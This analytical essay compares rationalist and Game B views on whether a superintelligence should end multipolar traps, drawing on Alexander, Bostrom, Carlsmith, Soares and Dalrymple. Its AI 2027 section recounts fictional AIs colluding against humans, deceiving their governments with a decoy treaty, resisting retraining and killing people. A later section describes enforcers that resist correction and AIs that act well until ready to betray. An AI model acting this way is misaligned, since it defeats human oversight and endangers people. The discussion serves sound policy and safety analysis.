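# Objections to a Coordinating Superintelligence in Metacrisis Thought

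## Multipolar traps, singletons and the metacrisis

In a multipolar trap, each party makes its best move given what the others may do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had shown restraint. Arms races are the usual example, and another is fishing fleets that empty a sea they all depend on. Some writers in the rationalist community, an online circle around the forum LessWrong, argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could end such traps. Other writers, some of them from a loose movement called Game B, worry about the same traps under the heading of the "metacrisis" but reject this proposal. The two sides disagree about whether a central AI could hold that much power without capture, meaning a takeover by some party that uses it for its own ends, and about whether rivals could coordinate without such an AI.

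### A game between two laboratories

Two AI labs must each decide whether to develop their next system slowly, with time for safety testing, or to race. If both go slowly, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 5, while the slow lab gets 0. If both race, they split the market and release inadequately tested systems, for a payoff of 1 each. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters for the first part of the argument. The table shows the payoffs for one lab, and the other lab faces the same figures. The last column is explained below.

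| | This lab slows | This lab races | This lab races and pays a fine of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other lab slows | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Other lab races | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

If the second lab slows, the first lab gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second lab races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for the first lab in both cases, so game theorists say that racing "dominates". The same is true for the second lab, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

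Neither lab has made a mistake. Both may see where they are heading and wish they were not, but a lab that slows down alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Promises do not help, because a lab that trusts its rival to keep a promise gains 2 by breaking its own.

If an outside party fines any lab that races, racing against a rival that slows is worth 5 minus the fine, which is less than the 3 from slowing once the fine exceeds 2. Racing against a rival that races is worth 1 minus the fine, which is less than the 0 from slowing once the fine exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes slowing the dominant choice, so both labs slow, each gets 3, and neither is fined.

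With a weaker fine of 1.5, racing still beats slowing against a slow rival (3.5 to 3) but does worse against a racing one (−0.5 to 0), so each lab wants to race while the other slows. The fine has to be likely as well as large. If the enforcer catches only half of all racers, it must charge more than 4, and if it catches one in ten, more than 20. An enforcer therefore needs both force and good information about what the labs are doing.

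The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and both camps agree that it needs an outside enforcer. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, the podcast host Jim Rutt remarks that the known answer to the prisoner's dilemma is a mob boss who will kill anyone who defects. His guest Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best-known writer on the metacrisis, agrees that in practice people handle such cases by imposing a worse punishment from outside the game. The camps disagree over superintelligence because they dispute who could impose that penalty on the world's most powerful actors, and what everyone else would lose by having such an enforcer.

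The trap depends on a lab that races alone doing better than it would under mutual restraint. If an untested system were as likely to ruin the lab that built it as anyone else, the 5 might be a 2, and each lab would prefer to slow down for as long as it trusted the other to do the same. That would be a much milder problem, one of trust. Whether real laboratories face the 5 or the 2 is an empirical question, and what their managers believe about it matters a good deal.

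### What counts as a singleton

A national regulator can levy the fine when both laboratories are in its country, but if they are in rival states, those states are in a multipolar trap with each other. Schmachtenberger's example on The Jim Rutt Show is the United Nations, which cannot make a nuclear-armed member give up its weapons because nobody could carry out a threat against that member.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

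Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a friendly superintelligence, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. He also counts cases with no central ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would act as one agency in his broad sense. A singleton could also arise from the spread of a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. In the game above, such a code has the same effect as the fine if a lab that races loses more than 2 points' worth of dealings with the rest of the world.

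These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, the seizure of a decisive technological lead by one state or clique, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards something dreadful. The main drawback, he says, is that a bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it. If one state goes bad today, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life can be better. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever.

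Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He also stresses that a singleton could contain great variety, and that a machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving the rest alone. These are claims about what is possible, and the 2005 note contains little about how anyone would ensure the good kind.

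A coordinating superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans that prevents or resolves multipolar traps, by ruling or by enforcing agreements that others have made. It would be a singleton if it ruled the world, but might not be if it only enforced a treaty and the parties could still switch it off.

Everyone who favours such a system wants it to be aligned. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what some person or group wants or would endorse, but this definition does not specify which person or group. Jonah Wilberg, who writes about both the metacrisis and AI policy, observes in *Metacrisis and AI governance* (2025) that an AI that faithfully serves one person does not guarantee a good outcome, and neither does one that faithfully serves current norms and institutions.

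### The metacrisis, Game B and Moloch

The idea of the metacrisis is that the main global risks share underlying causes, so removing risks one at a time buys only a little time. In *Metacrisis*, Wilberg traces the idea from a 1970 Club of Rome document on the world's interconnected "meta-system of problems" to a 2015 volume that brought the word into use among integral theorists, who try to combine the sciences with accounts of inner life. He sorts later versions into two kinds. Writers such as the philosopher of education Zak Stein and the chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson attribute the risks mainly to culture and the psyche, while Schmachtenberger attributes them mainly to incentives and competition.

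Schmachtenberger's argument, as he gave it on The Jim Rutt Show, begins with lions and gazelles. When lions get faster, they eat the slow gazelles, and the next generation of gazelles is faster too, so neither side gains a lasting advantage. But human tools, such as a trawler with a mile-long net, improve far faster than fish can adapt. He credits the philosopher Forrest Landry with helping him see this difference between technology and evolution. When groups are also rivals, and each reserves the right to win at the expense of outsiders or the commons, the harm grows with the power of the tools until the system breaks. He calls such root causes "generator functions". Preventing one disaster does not remove them, so another soon follows. The alternative he seeks is a "third attractor", which *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (Schmachtenberger, 2022) contrasts with both chaotic breakdown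 and authoritarian control.

Game B is a more practical cousin of this line of thought. It seeks a social order that does not run on rivalry, and calls the existing one Game A. Rutt and the entrepreneur Jordan Hall founded it, and they recalled on the podcast Denizen that it grew out of an attempt to start a political party, the Emancipation Party. The first group later broke up and went into what they call "spore mode". Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, died in 2026, as Laurenson notes in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026)*. The course *A Journey to GameB* describes the movement's aim as "a metastable society emphasizing human well-being", where metastable roughly means able to absorb shocks without falling apart. How to reach such a society is much less settled.

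Both communities took their vocabulary for the problem from the same essay. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2014) borrowed the name of a god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the competition that erodes what people value. He hoped for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to defeat Moloch on humanity's behalf. The essay became a touchstone among rationalists. Wilberg thinks it probably shaped Schmachtenberger's outlook too, and finds him using the name in one of his earliest videos, from 2020. Schmachtenberger later used it to frame the race to build AI in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a long video conversation with the former poker player Liv Boeree. He accepts nearly all of Alexander's diagnosis but rejects the Gardener.

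### Whether Moloch is one thing

A shared word can hide the fact that its users are talking about several problems. Alexander gave fourteen examples of multipolar traps, among them cancer, low-wage capitalism, the prisoner's dilemma and an imaginary island of rats who give up art in order to survive. Wilberg denies that they have any common dynamic. He finds three, and *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* describes each of them:

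- Perverse incentives reward behaviour that harms the collective in the long run.
- Race dynamics force competitors to chase a narrow measure of success or lose to those who do.
- Evolutionary selection removes the agents that fail to compete, so that harmful conduct spreads through the population.

The difference between a race and selection is clearest in numbers. Alexander describes those who refuse to sacrifice a value as "dying out", but Wilberg points out in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* that nobody dies out in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once and get a poor result, and the game ends. He therefore proposes a model in which members of a large population meet at random, play the game and reproduce according to their payoffs.

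If the payoffs are the same as for the two laboratories and a share *x* of firms is cautious, a cautious firm earns 3*x* on average and a racing firm earns 1 + 4*x*. Racing firms always earn 1 + *x* more, so the cautious share shrinks towards zero, and a single racer is enough to start this process in a wholly cautious population. The average payoff eventually falls from 3 to 1, as before. Unlike in the two-lab game, where both players still wanted a way out, the firms that would have wanted one are gone.

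The remedy depends on which of these problems is present. A perverse incentive can do damage without competition, since a monopolist will still dump waste in a river if others bear the harm. Ordinary law can make the polluter pay, although Schmachtenberger doubts that such laws last, because the people who profit from the incentive have the money to change them. A race among a few known parties needs a credible penalty, or an agreement whose terms each side can check. Selection is harder to stop. A fine above 2 still works in Wilberg's model, but it has to apply to every new entrant indefinitely, and it has to cut into growth, since a firm that keeps expanding despite the fine will still take over. Under his post, Wilberg grants that cooperation can also survive in such models if players remember past games or mostly meet their neighbours.

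In *Meditations on Mot*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether Moloch is a real force. He compares it to an invented god of missing technology. Nobody needs a god to explain why we lack flying cars, because technologies don't exist until somebody builds them, and Ngo thinks the same is true of coordination. Wilberg replies that selection does reduce the share of cautious actors, and that this can fairly be called a force. The reply seems right about selection, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point for most of the other cases on Alexander's list.

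The second complaint is that Alexander assumes too much selfishness. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that lowering it from 100% to 95% would do much to help niceness win. That may hold in games with weaker incentives to defect. In the two-lab game, if 5% unselfishness means that each lab gives its rival's payoff a twentieth of the weight it gives its own, racing still dominates easily. That weight would have to exceed two thirds for slowing to be the better choice whatever the rival did.

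Wilberg wants to keep the word "Moloch", which he uses for one system with three dynamics. AI development plausibly contains all three. Investors reward speed regardless of harm to the public, rivals speed up to match one another, and a company that holds back for safety loses market share to one that does not. A treaty between two leading laboratories would directly address only the second dynamic.

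## The rationalist case for a superintelligence that ends the traps

Unlike a treaty or a national law, Alexander's Gardener would govern everyone, and no rival could replace it. Most of Alexander's argument is about competition in general, and AI comes in only near the end. Bostrom makes a more guarded case for a single world order and treats a machine as one of several things that could run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spent years working out how to build a safe superintelligence, but by 2025 they were campaigning for a worldwide halt to building one.

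### What has held competition back

According to Alexander, competitors in every trap sacrifice something they care about to get ahead. Once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead and what they sacrificed is gone. The process repeats when another chance to get ahead this way comes up.

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already eliminated things like art. First, resources are sometimes plentiful. Animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor feast until their numbers catch up, and he thinks the present age is a similar period of plenty. Second, bodies have limits, so a slave owner who allowed no food or sleep would soon get less work done. Third, markets and elections reward people for satisfying others, so an Ethiopian coffee plantation has to please its American customers and offer terms that local workers will accept. Fourth, people coordinate through governments,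 guilds, religions and friendships, which all have rules and ways of punishing those who break them.

He expects technology to wear away the spare resources, the bodily limits and the rewards for pleasing people. The plantation might discover a pesticide that raises its yield but makes its customers ill without their knowing why, or buy a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than any worker. Competition would then give the owners no reason to look after those customers or workers. Once machines do every job better than humans, people would have nothing to sell and little money to spend, so an economy could grow without serving them at all.

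His example of a bodily limit is the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible. By the movement's own reckoning, if its members start as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be about half of the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right if all the children stay (the share goes from 2% to 7.5%, then 25%, then 57%). But if 80% of them leave, which is usual for very religious families according to the movement's own literature, each couple keeps only 1.6 of its eight children, and the movement shrinks by a fifth every generation. Alexander worries about groups that could copy and paste themselves. A computer program can do that in minutes, and each copy would start with the original's goals, so there would also be none of the defections that defeat the Quiverfull plan.

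Coordination is the remaining protection, and the internet has made some kinds of it easier. But people can enforce an agreement only if they have most of the force on their side, and a superintelligence would probably be stronger than all of them together.

### Why a walled garden falls

Alexander has two doubts about government, the obvious gardener for its own territory. The first is that officials compete with one another for votes, donations and promotion, so governments fall into traps of their own. Giving a single ruler all the power could prevent this, and his limited defense of monarchy is that a king who has already won every contest doesn't need to sacrifice anything to win the next one. The second doubt is that everyone would then depend on the king's character. Alexander describes the choice between tyranny and disorder as a really hard problem.

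Alexander's second doubt concerns a proposal by the blogger Warg Franklin, who wanted a planned, traditional society under strong authority to control capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. Even if it worked, Alexander replies, and the society banned dangerous research and made its economy serve its people, the countries around it would do neither. The society could then lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more on keeping them out.

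The more the garden's values slow its growth, the faster military spending takes over its economy. Suppose the garden and a rival start with economies of the same size, the rival grows at 5% a year and the garden at 3%, and the rival spends 5% of its output on arms. To match that spending, the garden must devote 13% of its output to arms after fifty years, 34% after a century and about 90% after 150 years. If the garden grew at 4.8%, the figure after 150 years would still be below 7%.

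The argument holds only if decency is a competitive disadvantage, and Alexander's own evidence for this is mixed. He says that capitalist democracies have done so much better than other systems because they tied competition to satisfying customers and voters, which suggests that kinder societies have often been stronger. He replies that this link will break as machines replace workers and customers, but this is a forecast about technology that the theory of multipolar traps does not guarantee.

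### The Gardener

Alexander reasons that if no garden with neighbours can last, a safe garden must have no neighbours. He concludes that the only way to save human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values."

His method for ending the traps comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Once people can design a machine smarter than themselves, that machine can design a smarter one, and so on, in a loop that might run very fast. He thinks humanity would be doomed if several competitors entered the loop together. But because the loop could run so fast, one system might get far enough ahead to permanently suppress all competition, including competition for its own position.

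Alexander sees two ways for this to end badly. In one, taken from Yudkowsky, the winning machine pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and uses up everything else. In the other, from the economist Robin Hanson, nobody wins, and human minds running on computers copy and edit themselves to compete until they have discarded art, love and perhaps consciousness. In the good ending, the winner has human values and, Alexander writes, "can kill Moloch dead".

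The machine matters because a human monarch doesn't fit Alexander's description of one, as readers of the essay soon pointed out. A king needs generals, bureaucrats and courtiers to carry out his orders, and he is always competing to keep them from replacing him, so he has incentives like anybody else. A superintelligence that could do the work of the generals and bureaucrats wouldn't depend on them. It would be the first ruler who really had won every competition, at least once it no longer needed the people who built it.

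### Bostrom's reasons for a single world order

Bostrom gives reasons for a singleton that don't depend on a war of all against all. A singleton could deal with the evolutionary pressures he fears by deliberately changing which traits help members of a population spread. And if a state or clique with a decisive technological lead would otherwise take over the world, a singleton that people had set up beforehand could share the benefits more evenly.

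He also thinks that history has been moving this way, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. The two boldest attempts at a limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, and he expects that another catastrophe could speed up the trend. He thinks better surveillance, lie detection and AI would help a singleton to form, while cryptography could make a centralised one harder to run. He warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very dangerous in a world where opponents have real power, and that trying to prevent one could also be very dangerous in some situations.

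A trend from bands to nations is weak evidence about what comes after nations, and he offers the forecast only as his opinion. He later sharpened the argument by asking what would happen if a single invention were enough to destroy civilisation.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck, because people cannot put a ball back.

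Bostrom's illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret, since he would have had to explain it to the colleagues he wanted to silence, and others would have discovered it anyway. A ban on nuclear physics would not have stopped everyone. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass, using informers, raids and executions on the spot, while many cities were lost.

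Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so many are selfish and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

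Ordinary policing would not be enough if anyone could make a weapon that let one person devastate civilisation. If one person in a hundred million wanted to use it, that would be eighty people in a world of eight billion. Even if the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of them, there would be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 8%, but if eighty new people tried every year, it would reach 55% over a decade. Bostrom therefore says that being generally able to survive such inventions would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time, and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did.

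This gives the Gardener's supporters a second argument for the same need. They no longer have to show that competition erodes every value, because one unlucky discovery would be enough. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that there is some reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that other considerations might outweigh it. The governance could come from one dominant power or from strong international institutions, so the argument does not specifically support a superintelligence. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, appears to doubt that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

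### Which claims carry the conclusion

The case for a coordinating superintelligence combines four claims: traps get worse as technology improves, order in only part of the world cannot last, people can align a superintelligence, and the first one can win outright.

If true, the claims about traps and partial order show that the world needs coordination everywhere, but not who should provide it. A world republic would be enough, and so would a treaty that every major power obeyed. The case for a superintelligence also needs the other two claims, and whether it succeeds depends on how they combine.

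| | People can align the AI | People cannot align the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One system gets decisively ahead | The Gardener | A single ruler with the wrong goals |
| Several systems stay level | Rival AIs, each serving its owner, with the traps still in place unless they can strike a bargain | Rival AIs that serve nobody |

If one system is bound to get decisively ahead, somebody or something will hold that much power whether or not anyone should, and all that remains is to make sure it has good goals. In the same spirit, Alexander says that humanity is about to "lift something to Heaven", which might be Moloch or something on our side. This is the strongest version of the case because it should move even people who hate the idea of a world ruler. It also rules out the option they would prefer, that nobody builds such a system.

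The claim that the first system will win is less secure than he makes it sound. Even if people can build a machine smarter than themselves, the self-improvement loop may run slowly, and the value of a lead depends on its speed. If a system's abilities double every month, a rival three months behind has one-eighth of the leader's ability. If they double every year, the leader's advantage is about 19%, and the rival may well close the gap through its own work or by theft. Ability is not one number, but the comparison holds for any measure that grows in this way.

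Alignment is the more important of the two AI claims, because the more certain it is that the first superintelligence will rule, the worse it is to build one that does not care about people. In his essay, Alexander says almost nothing about how to align a machine. He treats a Gardener with human values as one possible ending and urges people to aim for it.

### Doubts inside the rationalist camp

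Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share most of these premises. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, part of his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that Alexander first presents a painful trade-off between disorder and a tyranny like Stalin's, and then seems to choose. Carlsmith reads him as someone who "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

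He thinks Yudkowsky often does the same. Yudkowsky has argued that somebody must use AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to give a rough idea of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else a group could do with that much power.

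A defender might say that Stalin is the wrong comparison, because an aligned Gardener would by definition have good values. The risk would then be that the people who switched it on were wrong about its values and had no way to correct the mistake. Bostrom's point that a bad singleton has no neighbours would still fully apply.

Carlsmith also objects to how this line of thought treats power. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, any sufficiently capable agent will seek control of the future, because control is useful for nearly every goal. The AI that people fear and the AI that they hope for would then both seize everything, and the only thing wrong with the bad one would be its goals. Carlsmith thinks this picture leaves out much of what people have learned about power, often through terrible suffering, and have built into pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances.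 He concedes that these traditions grew out of conflicts among humans and may not transfer well to a contest with machines that might feel nothing.

He does not oppose control as such. He finds the risk from AI disturbingly substantial, and he thinks that if the reasons for banning home-made bioweapons also apply to AI, people should accept what follows. He thinks arguments between top-down and bottom-up order are often matters of mood, when the answer depends on the details of how much being good disadvantages an agent in a competition and how well agents smarter than humans would coordinate on their own.

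Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that Yudkowsky seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If Yudkowsky is right, several superintelligences could make binding agreements, and so would not need a Gardener to stop them from ruining one another. Others have developed this idea into proposals for treaties enforced by AI. Humans might still do badly out of a bargain among machines. But in that case Alexander would need a separate argument for his claim that several systems at once would mean doom and that only a single ruler can prevent it.

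### From building the Gardener to banning it

Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained his position in November 2025 on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. Hagens comes to the subject from energy and ecology and speaks of the metacrisis himself, so the conversation was a direct exchange between the two communities.

According to Soares, Yudkowsky founded the institute to build AI as fast as possible, believing that a truly smart machine would not be so stupid as to do anything destructive. He later decided that intelligence did not guarantee good aims. Soares then spent about ten years on alignment, because solving a technical problem looked easier than persuading the world to stop. AI advanced too quickly for that plan. Soares calls the book that he and Yudkowsky published in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a relatively desperate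 resort.

He has given up on alignment for now because engineers grow modern AI systems rather than designing them line by line. An automated process adjusts a vast quantity of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will pursue. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them drives that used to go along with having children, and humans later invented birth control. He expects an AI to acquire drives that merely went along with success in training. He likens alignment to turning lead into gold, which modern physics can do and medieval alchemists could not, so he does not say it is impossible. But if a failed attempt would have killed everyone, he says, the right advice to the alchemists was to wait.

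He wants the halt to be worldwide and says he has never argued for one country to stop alone. A treaty would track the specialised chips that training requires and put monitors in data centres, so that companies could keep running existing systems but not train more powerful ones. He considers this easier than policing uranium, because only a few factories can make the chips. As a first step, the United States could say it will stop if everyone else does. Without a treaty, he thinks frightened states might watch and sabotage one another's projects.

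Hagens objected that the obstacle is the trap itself. A company head who accepted everything Soares said would stop only if he were sure the others would too, and he could never be sure. Soares agreed about the companies but not about governments. He thinks political leaders have not understood what the heads of the laboratories openly admit, and that they would see the race differently if they did.

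In the example of the two laboratories, racing against a rival that slowed down was worth 5, and mutual restraint was worth 3. If a leader sees only a 50% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, and counts losing control as 0, which is generous to racing, then racing is worth 2.5. The leader would rather hold back as long as the rival does. The break-even point is 60%, so a leader who puts the chance at 80% values racing at 4 and still wants to race. Soares is therefore right that belief in the danger could remove the dilemma, but the belief would have to be strong, and both sides would have to hold it and know that the other did.

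Soares dismisses the fear that such a regime would mean totalitarian world government. He says it need be no more invasive than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on intrusiveness but less comforting on results. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. That counts as a success because states can have nuclear weapons without using them. But if the first superintelligence kills everyone, as Soares expects, the regime can't allow even one exception. He therefore has to argue that chips are much easier to monitor than uranium. That seems true today, but he concedes that it won't last. A human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, so there must be far more efficient ways to build intelligence, and someone will eventually find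 them.

Neither man has given up the goal. When Hagens asked Soares on The Great Simplification what he would do with a magic wand, Soares said that he would think hard first and might try some indirect scheme, but that the easiest thing would be to create a friendly superintelligence, since "there's a lot of problems you can solve with some smarter friends". His caution is in keeping with Yudkowsky's older idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

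His programme is in tension with Alexander's claim that a Gardener is the only way out. The race to superintelligence is perhaps the hardest trap to escape, because the rewards for winning are enormous and the competitors are rival great powers. If governments can agree to stop the race and verify that everyone has stopped, they will have escaped that trap without a superintelligence's help. If they can't, then on Soares's account everyone will die before anyone can build a friendly superintelligence.

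## Treaties enforced by AI and coalitions of AIs

An AI could help end a race without ruling anyone. A ruler, such as Alexander's Gardener, picks the goals and makes the rules. An enforcer penalizes violations of rules that other parties have agreed on. An adviser finds possible bargains or spots cheating, and people remain free to ignore it. Enforcers and advisers need less power than a ruler, at least in theory, so they might appeal to people who would never accept a Gardener.

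*AI 2027* describes an enforcer called Consensus-1 in some detail. It is a fictional scenario from April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Consensus-1 in the two endings

In the story, the American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, some of OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. In both endings, Consensus-1 ends the arms race between the United States and China.

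If the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. Agent-5 and the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, then agree to support each other against the humans, while each persuades its own country's military that it needs new weapons. In 2029 the two AIs propose that both countries replace them, under international monitoring, with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they say will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Consensus-1 instead inherits a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It waits until success is nearly certain, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

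If the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and starts again with systems whose reasoning people can read, which lead to Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American masters want. DeepCent-2 cares nothing for China, and in July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space between them, and the stronger American side gets the larger share. Since neither trusts the other, they design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal regardless of any later orders or retraining. They also write a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

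Humans don't design the enforcer in either ending. In one, the people who trust it are killed. In the other, the American government gets roughly what it was promised and the Chinese government is overthrown. The scenario is a forecast and explicitly does not recommend the slowdown ending. According to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project hopes instead for agreements that countries verify through the chips, and for democratic decisions about what superintelligent systems should value. He puts the odds of such a future at 25–30%.

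### Why neither side would cheat

*AI 2027* argues in an appendix that if engineers can align a superintelligence with a company's rulebook, they can also align it with a treaty. Both countries would then replace their old chips at the same pace with new ones that can run only the treaty's AI. A country that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as all of its rival's.

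The protection is weaker when one side starts well ahead. The table shows a cheating country's strength divided by the combined strength of everything it would have to fight, assuming force is proportional to chips. A figure above 1 means the cheating country has the advantage.

| Share of chips replaced | Cheater has as many chips as its rival | Cheater has five times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
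| 10% | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent in December 2027. With that lead, the United States could still break the deal and win until 40% of the chips had been replaced. *AI 2027* suggests replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten this period. But China would still have to trust the United States for a while, even though the enforcer was meant to make trust unnecessary.

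### Why an enforcer is hard to correct

An enforcer has to find out whether the parties are complying. *AI 2027* lists several ways to do this, including spies, inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, and monitoring devices sealed in a box with each chip. It assumes that both countries will hide some data centres anyway. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so a little cheating wouldn't matter much at first.

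An AI that only improved monitoring would still help. In the game between the two laboratories, raising the chance of catching a cheat from 10% to 90% would cut the fine needed to deter cheating from 20 to about 2.2, and governments could impose the fine themselves. But they would have to be able to punish a nuclear-armed state, which Schmachtenberger doubts anyone can do.

Monitoring alone doesn't bring governments to an agreement either. In the story, the two governments have been working on verification technology by December 2027 but still have no deal. Neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would prove the other's honesty. Lie detectors don't solve this, because China wouldn't trust American ones and its own AI might sabotage Chinese ones. The same doubt applies to an enforcer designed by two AIs.

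Good monitoring also makes mistakes harder to fix. If people discovered years later that the treaty had a terrible flaw, or that the enforcer was reading a clause in a way nobody intended, they might want to build and test a replacement enforcer. The existing enforcer would treat this as a secret AI project, which it is designed to detect.

The AI also has to resist retraining, or either government could train the copies on its own territory to favour that government. But an AI that rejects every attempt to change it will also reject repairs. One possible compromise is for it to accept only changes that both governments approve. That would work for mistakes that hurt both sides, but a government that gained from a mistake could veto the repair. And if the AI were deceiving both governments, neither would know that it needed repairing.

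An AI that enforces a treaty also needs enough force to punish whoever breaks it. In *AI 2027*, this AI runs on most of the chips in the US and China. If it ran on two thirds of them, it would be twice as strong as the two governments combined, so they couldn't get rid of it even if they agreed to.

All this matters less if the enforcer is aligned, but in both endings an ordinary person in 2029 would see the arms race over, diseases being cured and poverty disappearing. An AI that planned to betray people would behave well until it was ready, so its good behaviour is very little evidence that it is safe. Even the people who build Safer-4 can't be sure it is safe, because AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests.

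### Dalrymple's case against waiting for a treaty

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, until recently ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. He used to hope for a worldwide agreement on how to use AI safely. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why he gave up that hope.

His original plan, from 2022, was to keep powerful AI in a secure container and give it only problems with one provably best answer, so that it couldn't hide anything in the answer. He estimates that such problems account for 5 to 12% of GDP. He still thinks this is technically possible, but it would work only if everyone with enough computing power used this method or an equivalent.

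Dalrymple gives two reasons why they won't. The first is a late 2025 Reuters report about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argues that even if the project fails, Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect success that a mutual slowdown no longer makes sense as a strategy. The second is that alignment is going better than he expected, so governments now have less to fear from their own AI than from a rival that secretly breaks the agreement.

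Dalrymple puts the chance of doom below 5%. In the game between the laboratories, a leader who was 95% sure of keeping control would value racing against a slower rival at 4.75, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Dalrymple agrees with Soares that everyone would stop if they all believed the risk was very high, and says coordination would be easy if the risk were 50% or more. So the two men disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is. Dalrymple says a frightening enough accident could change the calculation, though he thinks one is unlikely.

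He still thinks the United States and China could agree to stop releasing their most capable models openly and to offer them only with safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Both countries could accept this because it would let them keep racing each other.

### A coalition of aligned AIs

Dalrymple expects both rogue AIs and a large number of aligned ones. He says that good AIs are all good in the same way, while rogue AIs differ from one another. He therefore thinks the good ones could form a much stronger coalition, provided they could prove things to one another. For instance, a member could prove that a factory can make only protective masks, and so can't be making drones. Safeguarded AI is now building tools for such proofs and expects AIs to be their main users.

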